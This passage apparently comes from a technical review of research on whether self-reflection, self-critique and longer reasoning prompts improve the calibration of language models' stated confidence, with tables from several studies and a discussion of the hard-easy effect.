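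StrategyQA is the only dataset used by both Mei and colleagues and Zong and colleagues, and their results on it are fairly close. Zong and colleagues found that self-critique made calibration worse, while two of the three reviews tested by Mei and colleagues lowered average ECE and the strictest raised it slightly. The large improvements come from SimpleQA, where the models were wrong more than 60% of the time and usually stated high confidence. A general drop in confidence lowers ECE there, but it can make models underconfident on datasets where they were less overconfident to begin with.

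The prompts also push confidence in different directions. Asking the model to find flaws in a fixed answer can lower its confidence by producing reasons to doubt that answer. Zong and colleagues asked for a refined answer, which can raise confidence whether or not the refinement made the answer better. By the fifth round, the prompt also contains four earlier refinements, most of which probably agree with one another. That agreement looks like support, even though the same model wrote every version.

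The effect also depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen became more confident when asked to examine their answers, while o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama became less confident. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025) reports a similar difference in how models revise answers, with some better at keeping right answers and others better at correcting wrong ones. Prompts that strengthened one ability could weaken the other. A developer who uses a flaw-finding prompt with a new model therefore needs to check on graded questions whether the model's confidence rises or falls, and whether it changes more on wrong answers than on right ones.

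## Reflecting before the answer is given

A model that reflects before answering has no earlier answer to justify. But the reflection can change the answer as well as the confidence, so a lower ECE may simply result from more correct answers. Reflection at this stage can mean recalling facts, considering every possible answer in turn, or just reasoning for longer.

### Recalling facts before reasoning

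Fact-and-Reflection, the 2024 method of Zhao and colleagues, uses four separate requests to get facts, sources, reasoning and an answer from the model. Each request includes the model's earlier replies. The model supplies the facts and sources from memory, so it may invent either. None of the requests mentions uncertainty.

The main test used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is now very old, on 229 questions from StrategyQA and 100 short factual questions from Web Questions. Zhao and colleagues compared the method with other prompts and with versions missing some of its steps. The errors below are in percentage points, and the MacroCE values probably omit the usual factor of one half.

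| Prompt | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.3 | 54.6 |
| Chain of thought | 29.6 | 62.3 |
| Self-Ask (model poses and answers sub-questions) | 26.0 | 66.0 |
| Facts only | 26.4 | 72.3 |
| Facts and sources | 29.5 | 70.5 |
| Facts and reasoning | 28.4 | 60.5 |
| Facts, sources and reasoning (full method) | 22.8 | 47.0 |
| Full method, with an explained answer | 27.4 | 71.7 |

The full method has the lowest error on both measures, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that all its components are important. Oddly, though, adding sources to the facts raised ECE by 3.1 points and adding reasoning raised it by 2.0, but adding both lowered it by 3.6. Changing the last request from "Answer:" to "Explain and Answer:" then removed most of the improvement over the standard prompt. The steps may really interact, but with 329 questions, fairly random sampling and no confidence intervals, the results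 could also be due to chance.

Another experiment suggests that the facts matter more than the reasoning. On StrategyQA, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's facts with accurate ones written by people. ECE, here based on token probability, fell from 25.5 to 14.8, and adding the reasoning step lowered it only to 13.6. Accurate facts also make the questions easier, so some of the first drop probably came from the model answering more of them correctly.

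Zhao and colleagues ruled out prompt length as the explanation by varying the length of the final prompt. Fact-and-Reflection had a lower ECE than chain of thought at every length on both datasets. The method also lowered ECE on StrategyQA for three open models with 13 billion parameters, from 19.4 to 11.1 for Vicuna, from 17.1 to 10.1 for Baichuan 2, and from 19.3 to 15.4 for Llama 2.

### The missing results for stated confidence

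None of these figures measures stated confidence. The GPT-3 figures average results for token probability and P(True), and those for the three open models use token probability alone. Zhao and colleagues did ask GPT-3 to state its confidence, by adding "Confidence (0-1):" after its answer. Averaged over the eight other prompts they tested, stated confidence had an ECE of 42.7, compared with 41.3 for P(True) and 27.3 for token probability. They therefore dropped it from the later comparisons, and their appendix reports results by prompt only for the other two signals.

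| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.3% | 25.5 | 35.1 |
| Chain of thought | 67.2% | 25.0 | 34.3 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 64.0% | 13.9 | 31.6 |

Most of the calibration gain was in token probability. P(True) is closer to a stated confidence because it also asks the model to judge a finished answer. Its ECE fell by only 3.5 points, while accuracy rose by 3.7. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average P(True) was about 95% under both prompts, and the drop in ECE came entirely from better answers.

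Token probability did fall, by about eight points on the same assumption. But Zhao and colleagues average it over all the words of the answer, including any added comment such as "There will need to be further research", and they note that extra words make it unstable.

The appendix also gives an average ECE of 40.6 for stated confidence when Fact-and-Reflection is included. The other eight prompts average 42.7, which would imply an ECE of 23.8 for Fact-and-Reflection, a large improvement. But the same calculation for token probability gives −6.9, and ECE cannot be negative. The two sets of averages therefore cannot come from the same data, and 23.8 is not a usable estimate.

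The remaining evidence is a plot of the confidence levels GPT-3 stated. They were more spread out and generally lower with Fact-and-Reflection than with chain of thought, but still too high. In the paper's opening example, however, GPT-3.5 states more confidence after it recalls facts. So the paper provides no direct evidence that Fact-and-Reflection, the best-known prompt for reflecting before the answer, improves the calibration of stated confidence.

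Later researchers have nevertheless used it for that purpose. *REHEARSE* (2025), a study of training models to state their confidence better, includes a version that tells the model to "reflect on how certain you are" before giving its answer and confidence. The original third request asks only for reasoning about the question, so results from one version may not apply to the other.

### Answers that express concern

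Fact-and-Reflection also made GPT-3 more likely to comment on its own answer, which Zhao and colleagues call expressing concern. Asked whether the musician Post Malone is afraid of needles, the model correctly answered "False" but added that there was not yet enough evidence. Asked whether someone with celiac disease should avoid spaghetti, it wrongly answered "False" and added that it depends on the ingredients. GPT-3 made such comments in 8.8% of answers with Fact-and-Reflection and 3.9% with chain of thought. When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to choose one answer, the share with Fact-and-Reflection rose to 59.2%.

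The model was less accurate when it expressed concern. With Fact-and-Reflection, it was right on 25% of the questions where it expressed concern and 67.0% of the others. With chain of thought the difference was much smaller, 60.2% against 69.9%. Token probability was also 13.2% lower on average when the model expressed concern.

The 25% is based on only about 29 answers, and some of them were probably marked wrong because the model declined to answer. When asked whether an owl monkey would enjoy a strawberry, for example, it wrote that it could not answer with current evidence. That is a reasonable warning to a user, but it cannot match the reference answer "True". Part of the link between concern and error may therefore come from such non-answers.

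Zhao and colleagues suggest using such comments to decide when to look something up. When they supplied outside information for the questions on which the model had expressed concern, accuracy improved by 68.0%, compared with 15.0% for an equal number of random questions. Questions with low initial accuracy have more room to improve, which is also why a developer would want to find them. This method uses the words of the answer, so the model doesn't need to state its confidence as a number.

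### Assessing every possible answer

If a question has a short list of possible answers, the model can reflect on each one before choosing. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, a May 2025 workshop paper by Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues at Amazon, applies this approach to rating conversations between users and chatbots. The model receives the conversation and a scale, such as 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For each point on the scale, it writes an initial assessment, reflects on possible errors, writes a final assessment and states the probability that this rating is correct. In the same reply, it chooses the rating with the highest probability as its answer and gives that probability as its confidence.

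A formula then adjusts the confidence. If the model's answer is rating $E$ and it gave rating $i$ the probability $C_i$, the adjusted confidence is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i\,W_i}{\sum_i C_i}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{1+|i-E|}.$$

The weight is 1 for the chosen rating, 1/2 for its neighbours, 1/3 for the next ones, and so on, because probability split between 3 and 4 reflects less uncertainty than probability split between 0 and 4. Suppose the model chooses rating 4 with a probability of 0.9 and gives one other rating 0.6. The adjusted confidence is 0.80 if the other rating is 3 and 0.68 if it is 0.

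Bodhwani and colleagues describe the formula as a remedy for overconfidence, but it lowers confidence only if the probabilities add up to more than 1. They may well do so, since the model judges each rating separately. If they add up to less than 1, the formula can raise confidence instead. For example, a model that gives one rating 0.3 and all the others 0 would end up with a confidence of 1.

The most complete results come from 314 private conversations, each about six turns long, that people had rated on eight qualities. The models were Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, which are both old now.

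| Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for each rating | 0.169 | 0.138 | 0.591 |
| With reflection | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.697 |
| With reflection and formula | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.740 |

Reflection made the confidence much better at separating right ratings from wrong ones, but it nearly doubled ECE and the Brier score. The formula then lowered ECE to slightly above its original value. Bodhwani and colleagues report that the formula reduces ECE by 41.9%, but this is correct only relative to ECE after reflection.

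Reflection probably made the models underconfident. Bodhwani and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.925 after reflection. AUPRC averages the accuracy of the most confident answers over all possible cutoffs. A single set of answers can have both this AUPRC and an AUROC of 0.697 only if at least about 78% of the answers are right. Overconfidence alone could then produce an ECE of at most about 0.22, but the ECE was 0.301. The inference is rough because the published scores are averages, but it would explain the results. Looking for errors in every rating lowered confidence on a task where the models were usually right, and the formula may have helped by raising it again.

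So the better discrimination can be partly credited to reflection, but the final calibration depends on the formula. It is unclear how much the formula would achieve alone, because the results for the private conversations don't include it without reflection. Bodhwani and colleagues did test it alone on HelpSteer2, a public set of 1,038 rated conversations. They report that it had a smaller effect than reflection, which improved both calibration and discrimination, and that combining the two worked best on average. Reflection alone therefore improved calibration on HelpSteer2 but not on the private conversations.

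In a simpler test on the private conversations, the model reflected and then stated one confidence instead of assessing every rating. Its ECE was 0.080, compared with 0.093 after chain of thought and 0.078 after arguing for and against the answer. The test had no version with a plain request for confidence. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the low ECE partly to the ratings being unevenly distributed and the confidences falling within a narrow range.

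Their cleanest evidence on discrimination comes from 13,600 factual statements, half of them true. The model only had to say how likely each statement was to be correct, so reflection could not change what it was judging, and the formula played no part. Simply asking for confidence gave an AUPRC of 0.700, where chance is 0.5. Reflection raised it to 0.890, close to the 0.910 of a probe trained on the model's internal activations. They do not report ECE for this test, so it doesn't show whether reflection improved calibration.

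### Wording that matches the model's internal confidence

A reflection prompt can also aim for confidence that agrees with the model's internal uncertainty instead of with the truth. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call this agreement faithful calibration, and they study words such as "probably" instead of percentages. To measure a model's internal confidence in a claim, they sample 20 more answers to the same question and count how many are consistent with the claim. Another model rates how decisive the original wording was, from 0 to 1. For an answer with $N$ claims, the faithfulness score is

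$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\bigr|.$$

The formula does not consider whether an answer is correct. Asked who wrote the screenplay for *Partner*, GPT-4o mini replied "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar". This was wrong, but the reply was fairly faithful because its wording had a decisiveness of 0.25 and the model's internal confidence was 0.10. A model that always gave the wrong answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would get a perfect score if it answered firmly.

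Faithfulness and accuracy-based calibration coincide only if the model's internal confidence is well calibrated. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation across datasets between faithfulness and the ECE of internal confidence for 16 models, and for nine of them it was between −0.25 and 0.25. A prompt that improves faithfulness may therefore barely improve accuracy-based calibration, or even worsen it.

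MetaFaith uses a strong model to write instructions that encourage metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. One kind tells the model being tested to reflect on its uncertainty before answering, for example by working out whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or an ambiguous question. Another tells the model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity" and adds a list of phrases with matching probabilities, such as 0.87 for "highly likely" and 0.51 for "about even". Liu and colleagues tested 20 instructions of each kind on PopQA, a set of questions about films, books and people. They also tested the list without any mention of metacognition. The baseline prompt already asks the model to hedge if it is uncertain.

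| Model | Baseline | Phrases only | Reflection | Sensitivity and phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.665 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.730 |

All of the instructions improved faithfulness. Telling the model which phrases to use, which is not reflection in any ordinary sense, alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from the best instruction, although Liu and colleagues call the metacognitive framing crucial.

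More hedging could also explain much of the improvement. The scores in the table average faithfulness evenly over levels of internal confidence, so that a model's most common level doesn't dominate. If every level from 0 to 1 occurs, a model that is always fully decisive scores 0.5. A model that phrases every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever its internal confidence, scores 0.75, which matches the best result in the table. To show that the instructions make models better at expressing their own uncertainty, a study would also need to find that decisiveness rises and falls with internal confidence. Liu and colleagues report this correlation, which was mostly weak, for their simple hedging prompts but not for MetaFaith.

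The measure of internal confidence is also flawed, because it treats consistently expressed doubt as certainty. GPT-4o mini repeatedly answered that the authorship of *The New Troy* was uncertain. Since nearly all the sampled answers agreed, its internal confidence was measured as 1.0, and its cautious wording counted as unfaithful.

Liu and colleagues also tried Fact-and-Reflection on four models and four datasets. It lowered faithfulness every time, from a range of 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. They take this as evidence that accuracy-based calibration methods can harm faithfulness. But the drop is suspiciously large. If all levels of internal confidence occur, the least faithful wording possible at every level still scores about 0.25, and 14 of the 16 results are lower. These results probably rest on a narrow range of confidence levels, which makes them hard to compare with the baseline.

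### More reasoning before the number

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long the model reasoned rather than the instruction it received. They tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a distilled Qwen model, on 270 questions from five datasets, which ranged from easy word problems and trivia to SimpleQA and a difficult mathematics competition. If the model reached its reasoning-token limit, they cut it off, sometimes mid-sentence. If it stopped early, they added "Wait," to make it continue. The model then gave its answer and stated its confidence.

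Every version of the prompt included instructions to "constantly reevaluate your confidence" while reasoning and to consider what might be missing. The experiment therefore varies the amount of self-reflection, but it cannot separate the effect of reflecting on confidence from the effect of thinking about the question.

Without reasoning, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%, and AUROC eventually reached 0.88. Average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

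Those figures describe discrimination, and Podolak and Verma do not report ECE. With 63% of answers right, the two averages imply an overall confidence of about 89%, still some 26 points too high. ECE must be at least that large. Reasoning made the stated confidence much more useful for ranking answers, but it was still too high to take as a probability.

Podolak and Verma explain the improvement by comparing stated confidence with semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. They sampled ten answers, each given without reasoning. They argue that a long chain of reasoning does something similar within a single reply, because the model writes down alternative answers and its confidence then summarizes how seriously it considered them. The next table compares the methods, including a version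 of stated confidence that used about as many tokens as the ten answers.

| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
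| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematical | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions give the best support for this explanation. Reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so the rise in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 cannot come from better answers. Even when a model can't give the correct date, its reasoning can produce several that seem equally plausible. However, the questions vary widely in difficulty, so some of the gain may come from distinguishing obscure SimpleQA questions from less obscure trivia questions, which a model can do without considering alternative answers.

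One printed example fits the explanation well. When asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, the model first suggests Cambridge, then considers Oxford and rejects it because the museum it remembers there is the Ashmolean. It answers Cambridge with 95% confidence. But its reasoning also includes "I'm pretty confident about that", the kind of remark the prompt encouraged, so the model could simply be restating such remarks as a number.

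This matters for Podolak and Verma's other piece of evidence, in which they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it predict the final answer from a list of candidates. The second model's uncertainty about its prediction identified DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851. They conclude that nearly all the information behind the confidence is in the text. That may be true, but the second model could have responded to expressions of doubt as easily as to a range of alternatives. The two measures were also only moderately correlated, at 0.57.

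Another problem is that the list of candidates may have revealed something about whether DeepSeek was right. The instructions required the list to include the correct answer, even if DeepSeek had never mentioned it. This could add an extra option only when DeepSeek's answer was wrong, and the extra option might have made the second model less certain.

Podolak and Verma go further and claim that the model has no internal sense of uncertainty to report until it has explored alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with Miao and Ungar's probes, which predicted a model's success rate from its activations before it had written anything. It seems more likely that the model has the information earlier but doesn't state it well in a short reply. DeepSeek R1-32B is also a poor model for showing that reasoning is necessary. It was trained to reason before answering, so skipping that step may disrupt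 its stated confidence in ways that wouldn't affect a model without that training.

Zhao and colleagues tried a prompt that has several imaginary experts discuss the question before the model answers. Its ECE was 33.0, worse than the standard prompt's 30.3. These figures come from token probability and P(True), but they suggest that alternatives in the text help only if the model considers them when judging its answer.

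The benefit may also be largest at the start of the reasoning. Podolak and Verma saw the sharpest gains in the first few hundred tokens. Mei and colleagues compared levels of effort in models that were already reasoning and found that more effort raised confidence in persistently wrong answers. Reasoning models normally write a long chain anyway, which may be one reason *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) attributes their stated confidence more to training and size than to prompts such as self-reflection. Even a short period of reasoning could help a model that would otherwise answer at once, but it removes much of the appeal of stated confidence, which is that it takes almost no extra tokens. In the matched comparison, the more informative confidence number took about fourteen times as many tokens.

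## Difficulty of the questions

Asking models to find flaws lowered ECE most on SimpleQA, where they were usually wrong. Asking DeepSeek Flash to take a second look worsened its calibration on trivia it mostly got right. The hard-easy effect may explain both results. If models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a prompt that lowers confidence will improve calibration on hard datasets and worsen it on easy ones.

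### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists described the hard-easy effect in people in the 1970s, and its simplest explanation doesn't require any general bias toward overconfidence. It is enough that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Suppose a model's accuracy over many datasets averages $\bar a$ and its confidence averages $\bar c$. On a dataset with accuracy $a$, its confidence moves by only a fraction $\beta$ of the difference from the average:

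$$\text{conf}(a) = \bar c + \beta\,(a - \bar a).$$

Subtracting accuracy gives the model's overconfidence on that dataset:

$$\text{conf}(a) - a = (\bar c - \bar a) + (1-\beta)(\bar a - a).$$

The term $\bar c - \bar a$ is general overconfidence, which is the same on every dataset. The other term is the hard-easy effect. If $\beta$ is below 1, this term is positive on datasets that are harder than average and negative on easier ones. For example, a model with no general overconfidence, an average accuracy of 70% and $\beta = 0.5$ states an average confidence of 55% on a dataset where it is right 40% of the time, and 80% on one where it is right 90% of the time. Mei and colleagues found a strong link between low accuracy and high ECE in reasoning models, which fits this pattern.

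Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and cannot tell hard questions from easy ones, it is calibrated when it states 70% confidence for every question. A researcher who then separates the questions by difficulty will find the model overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones, because it lacks information about difficulty.

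A reflection prompt can therefore help by lowering $\bar c$, which reduces confidence everywhere, or by raising $\beta$, which makes confidence respond more to difficulty. Only a higher $\beta$ improves calibration on both hard and easy datasets.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models, all now old. They committed to their main analyses in advance by preregistering the study, but they describe the comparison of difficulty across question sets as post hoc. The table averages their results for the individual models.

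| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
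| HaluEval | Judging answers supplied by the researchers | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by nine percentage points across all questions. Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but their results for individual models imply about 81% and 72%.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles, consistent with the hard-easy effect. However, they were more underconfident on SAT-EN than on SciQ, although SciQ was slightly easier. The form of the request may also matter. On SciQ and SAT-EN, the models had to give every option a probability, which may have lowered their confidence in their preferred answer, whereas on BoolQ they gave only one number. The HaluEval results are little help in judging the effect of difficulty because the researchers supplied the answers and fixed the share that were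 right.

The logic puzzles were easy for four of the models and very hard for the other seven, so the average across all eleven describes neither group well. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved more than 95% of the puzzles, and their average confidence was 94%. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, with an average confidence of 78%, and accounted for nearly all the overconfidence. These results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which every model gave a usable response.

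The prompts for SciQ, SAT-EN and LifeEval already included a little reflection, since they asked for a short explanation with "special consideration to how confident you should be". Michael and colleagues didn't test a version without this instruction, so its effect is unknown, but the hard-easy effect still appeared with it.

### Varying difficulty within one task

The six question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which the task is always the same. In one item, the model is told that an American man has lived at least 25 years. It estimates his age at death and states its confidence that the estimate is within five years of the truth. The sample reply is 78, with a confidence of 0.35. The 808 questions vary in the person's sex, the minimum age and the permitted error (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

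The correct confidence comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a person of the given sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The probability that someone who has reached age $a$ also reaches age $i$ is

$$S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j),$$

and a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years of the true age at death with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i.$$

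The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess could achieve. Allowing an error of 20 years instead of one makes a question much easier without changing the task. Each guess has an exact probability of being right, so luck doesn't affect the score. The best possible guesses would have an average probability of 56.8%, and the models' guesses averaged 53.4%. Since their guesses were nearly as good as possible, most of the miscalibration must come from their confidence.

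When the estimate had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by only 46, so $\beta$ was about 0.56. Linear interpolation between these two results puts the change from overconfidence to underconfidence at a true probability of about 66%.

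Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. Because the guesses were close to the best possible, the slope is roughly $1-\beta$. The last column of the table gives the share of responses that Claude Sonnet 4 judged to show strong signs of recalling figures from the life tables.

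| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Slope | Signs of recalled tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| o3 | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 71.0% |
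| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 | 71.5% |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six models classed as chat models and 0.17 for the five classed as reasoning models. Three of those five often seemed to recall the tables, which would let them calculate the probability instead of judging their own uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the best evidence that recall doesn't fully explain the low slopes, because its slope was also low and it showed almost no sign of using the tables.

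Michael and colleagues point out that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong or what information they lack. They suggest, but did not test, that prompts for reflection and self-criticism might help models in the same way. LifeEval would be well suited to testing this, because a prompt that merely lowered confidence would increase the underconfidence on the 20-year questions.

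Success on LifeEval might not carry over to factual questions, though. Each LifeEval question includes the permitted error, which indicates how hard the question is. The model also has to estimate how much human lifespans vary, which is different from judging whether it can recall a fact. An obscure factual question may contain few signs of its difficulty.

### Standard and hard tasks

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on easier and harder tasks. The standard subset came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. The hard subset came from more demanding benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. Together they contained 38 tasks in coding, mathematics, science and five other areas. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted this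 rating to an estimated probability of success.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the hard subset for all 12 models. These are the results for six of them.

| Model | Gap, standard subset | Gap, hard subset | Accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 0.108 | 0.372 | 38.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.025 | 0.196 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.102 | 0.340 | 52.4% |
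| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.157 | 0.331 | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 0.165 | 0.336 | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.252 | 0.492 | 26.6% |

The model names are the ones Bhattacharyya and colleagues use, but their link for "GPT 5.2 mini" leads to OpenAI's page for GPT-5.2, so it isn't certain which model they tested.

Only Claude was underconfident on the standard subset, and only slightly. The results therefore support only the half of the hard-easy effect in which overconfidence grows with difficulty. Low accuracy also did not always lead to extreme overconfidence. On the hard subset, Claude was right much less often than Gemini, but its confidence was closer to its accuracy. Adding each model's gap to its accuracy gives an average confidence on that subset of about 48% for Claude and 86% for Gemini.

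The comparison does not isolate difficulty, because the two subsets contain different tasks. In mathematics, for instance, one standard task is a yes-or-no question about whether a proof by induction is valid. The hard task consists of open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the benchmark's usual grading. Stricter grading would make the models look more overconfident than they are. Some standard tasks are also difficult. The models averaged 24% at finding checkmate in one move and 4% at giving the pronunciation of Japanese characters.

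In the same reply, the models rated six other things before their confidence, such as their effort, their ability and how well they had understood the task. These ratings are a brief form of self-assessment, but they seem to have had little effect on stated confidence. When four of the models rated only their confidence on a selection of standard tasks, the ratings closely matched the originals, scoring between 0.90 and 0.96 on a correlation-like measure of agreement.

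Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested a more explicit reflection prompt on the hard subset. The model first reflected on its confidence, effort or ability, then either answered the question or declined it. Without reflection, Claude was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered. This rose to 35.2% when it reflected on its confidence and 39.4% when it reflected on its effort. GPT and Gemini gained less than one percentage point. Reflection therefore helped Claude choose which questions to answer, rather than only making it more cautious.

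Their other measure, an F1 score, is less informative on such hard questions. It combines the share of declined questions the model would have got wrong with the share of its potential errors that it avoided. Claude's score rose from 0.32 without reflection to 0.59 when it reflected on effort. But Claude was wrong on 72% of the hard questions when it had to answer them all, so declining every question would have scored 0.84. The researchers left out the standard tasks because high accuracy leaves few errors for refusals to prevent. Those are also the tasks on which a reflection prompt could make a model refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

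### When reflection improves the answers

Difficulty also affects whether reflection makes the answers themselves better or worse. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) studied this with a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (March 2026), reprints the experiment with the same model and figures, so it is not new evidence about current models.

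The model answered each question four times independently, criticized each answer, and then gave a final answer after seeing all four answers and their critiques. On TruthfulQA, reflection raised an automatic score of the answers' similarity to truthful references from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, where the model also received the relevant text, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. When the model saw its four answers without the critiques, accuracy was 80.8%, so the critiques caused the drop.

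Li and colleagues then sorted the HotpotQA questions by how many of the initial answers were right. Reflection tended to help when most were wrong and to hurt when all were right. To get more cases of each kind, they altered facts in the text, such as a singer's nationality, and collected the resulting wrong answers. They mixed these with ordinary answers to make sets of ten and restored the original text before the model reflected. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the initial answers were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

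Much of this pattern could arise even if the critiques contained no insight. Without critiques, the model usually chose the most common answer among its attempts, but it did so less often with them. Any prompt that weakens this preference will help when the most common answer is wrong and hurt when it is right. The shift from helping to hurting can occur when well under 50% of attempts are right, because three matching right answers out of ten may outnumber any single wrong answer.

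The "easy" questions in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) are mostly ones that require only one paragraph of text. The "medium" questions require several, but a model built in 2018 answered them correctly with high confidence, and the "hard" questions are the rest. Li and colleagues wrongly describe these labels as human judgments of difficulty. The turning points therefore show that reflection remained useful for longer on questions that an earlier model had not answered correctly with high confidence, not necessarily on questions that people find difficult.

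The experiment measures answer quality, not the calibration of confidence, so it bears on calibration only indirectly. If the model was overconfident on HotpotQA and its confidence stayed the same, the drop in accuracy would have increased its overconfidence by about four points. But reflection may also change confidence, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

To predict when reflection would help, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate its understanding from −5 to 5 on 20 questions where all ten initial answers were wrong and 20 where all ten were right. It typically gave 4 or 5 in both cases, so its ratings did not identify the questions on which reflection was most likely to help.

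### Three meanings of difficulty

Researchers may call a question difficult because the model they are testing often gets it wrong, because people find it hard, or because earlier models failed it. Any of these definitions can make a reflection prompt look more useful than it is.

The hard-easy effect depends on the accuracy of the model under test, but that accuracy has to be measured on separate attempts. If a researcher sorts questions by whether the first answer was right, accuracy in the wrong group is zero, so any drop in confidence will improve calibration in that group, and changing the answers can only raise accuracy. Reflection will appear to help with "hard" questions even if it changes answers and confidence at random. To avoid this, a researcher can sort the questions by one set of attempts and test the prompt on another.

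Human ratings of difficulty are independent of the model's answers, but they may have little to do with what the model finds hard. For example, on the logic puzzles from the law school admission test, the seven models that did badly were overconfident by 41 points on average, while o3 solved 96.5% of the puzzles with an average confidence of 81.5%. A reflection prompt that lowered every confidence by ten points would reduce the seven models' average overconfidence to 31 points but increase o3's underconfidence from 15 points to 25. A researcher who tested only the weaker models might conclude that reflection helps with puzzles that people find hard, when the benefit depends on the model.

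Choosing questions that earlier models failed creates a subtler problem, most clearly in SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built this set of 4,326 questions. People wrote questions with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They then looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. When OpenAI and Anthropic models were tested on the final set, they answered between 5.1% and 42.7% of the questions correctly, and those asked for their confidence consistently overstated it.

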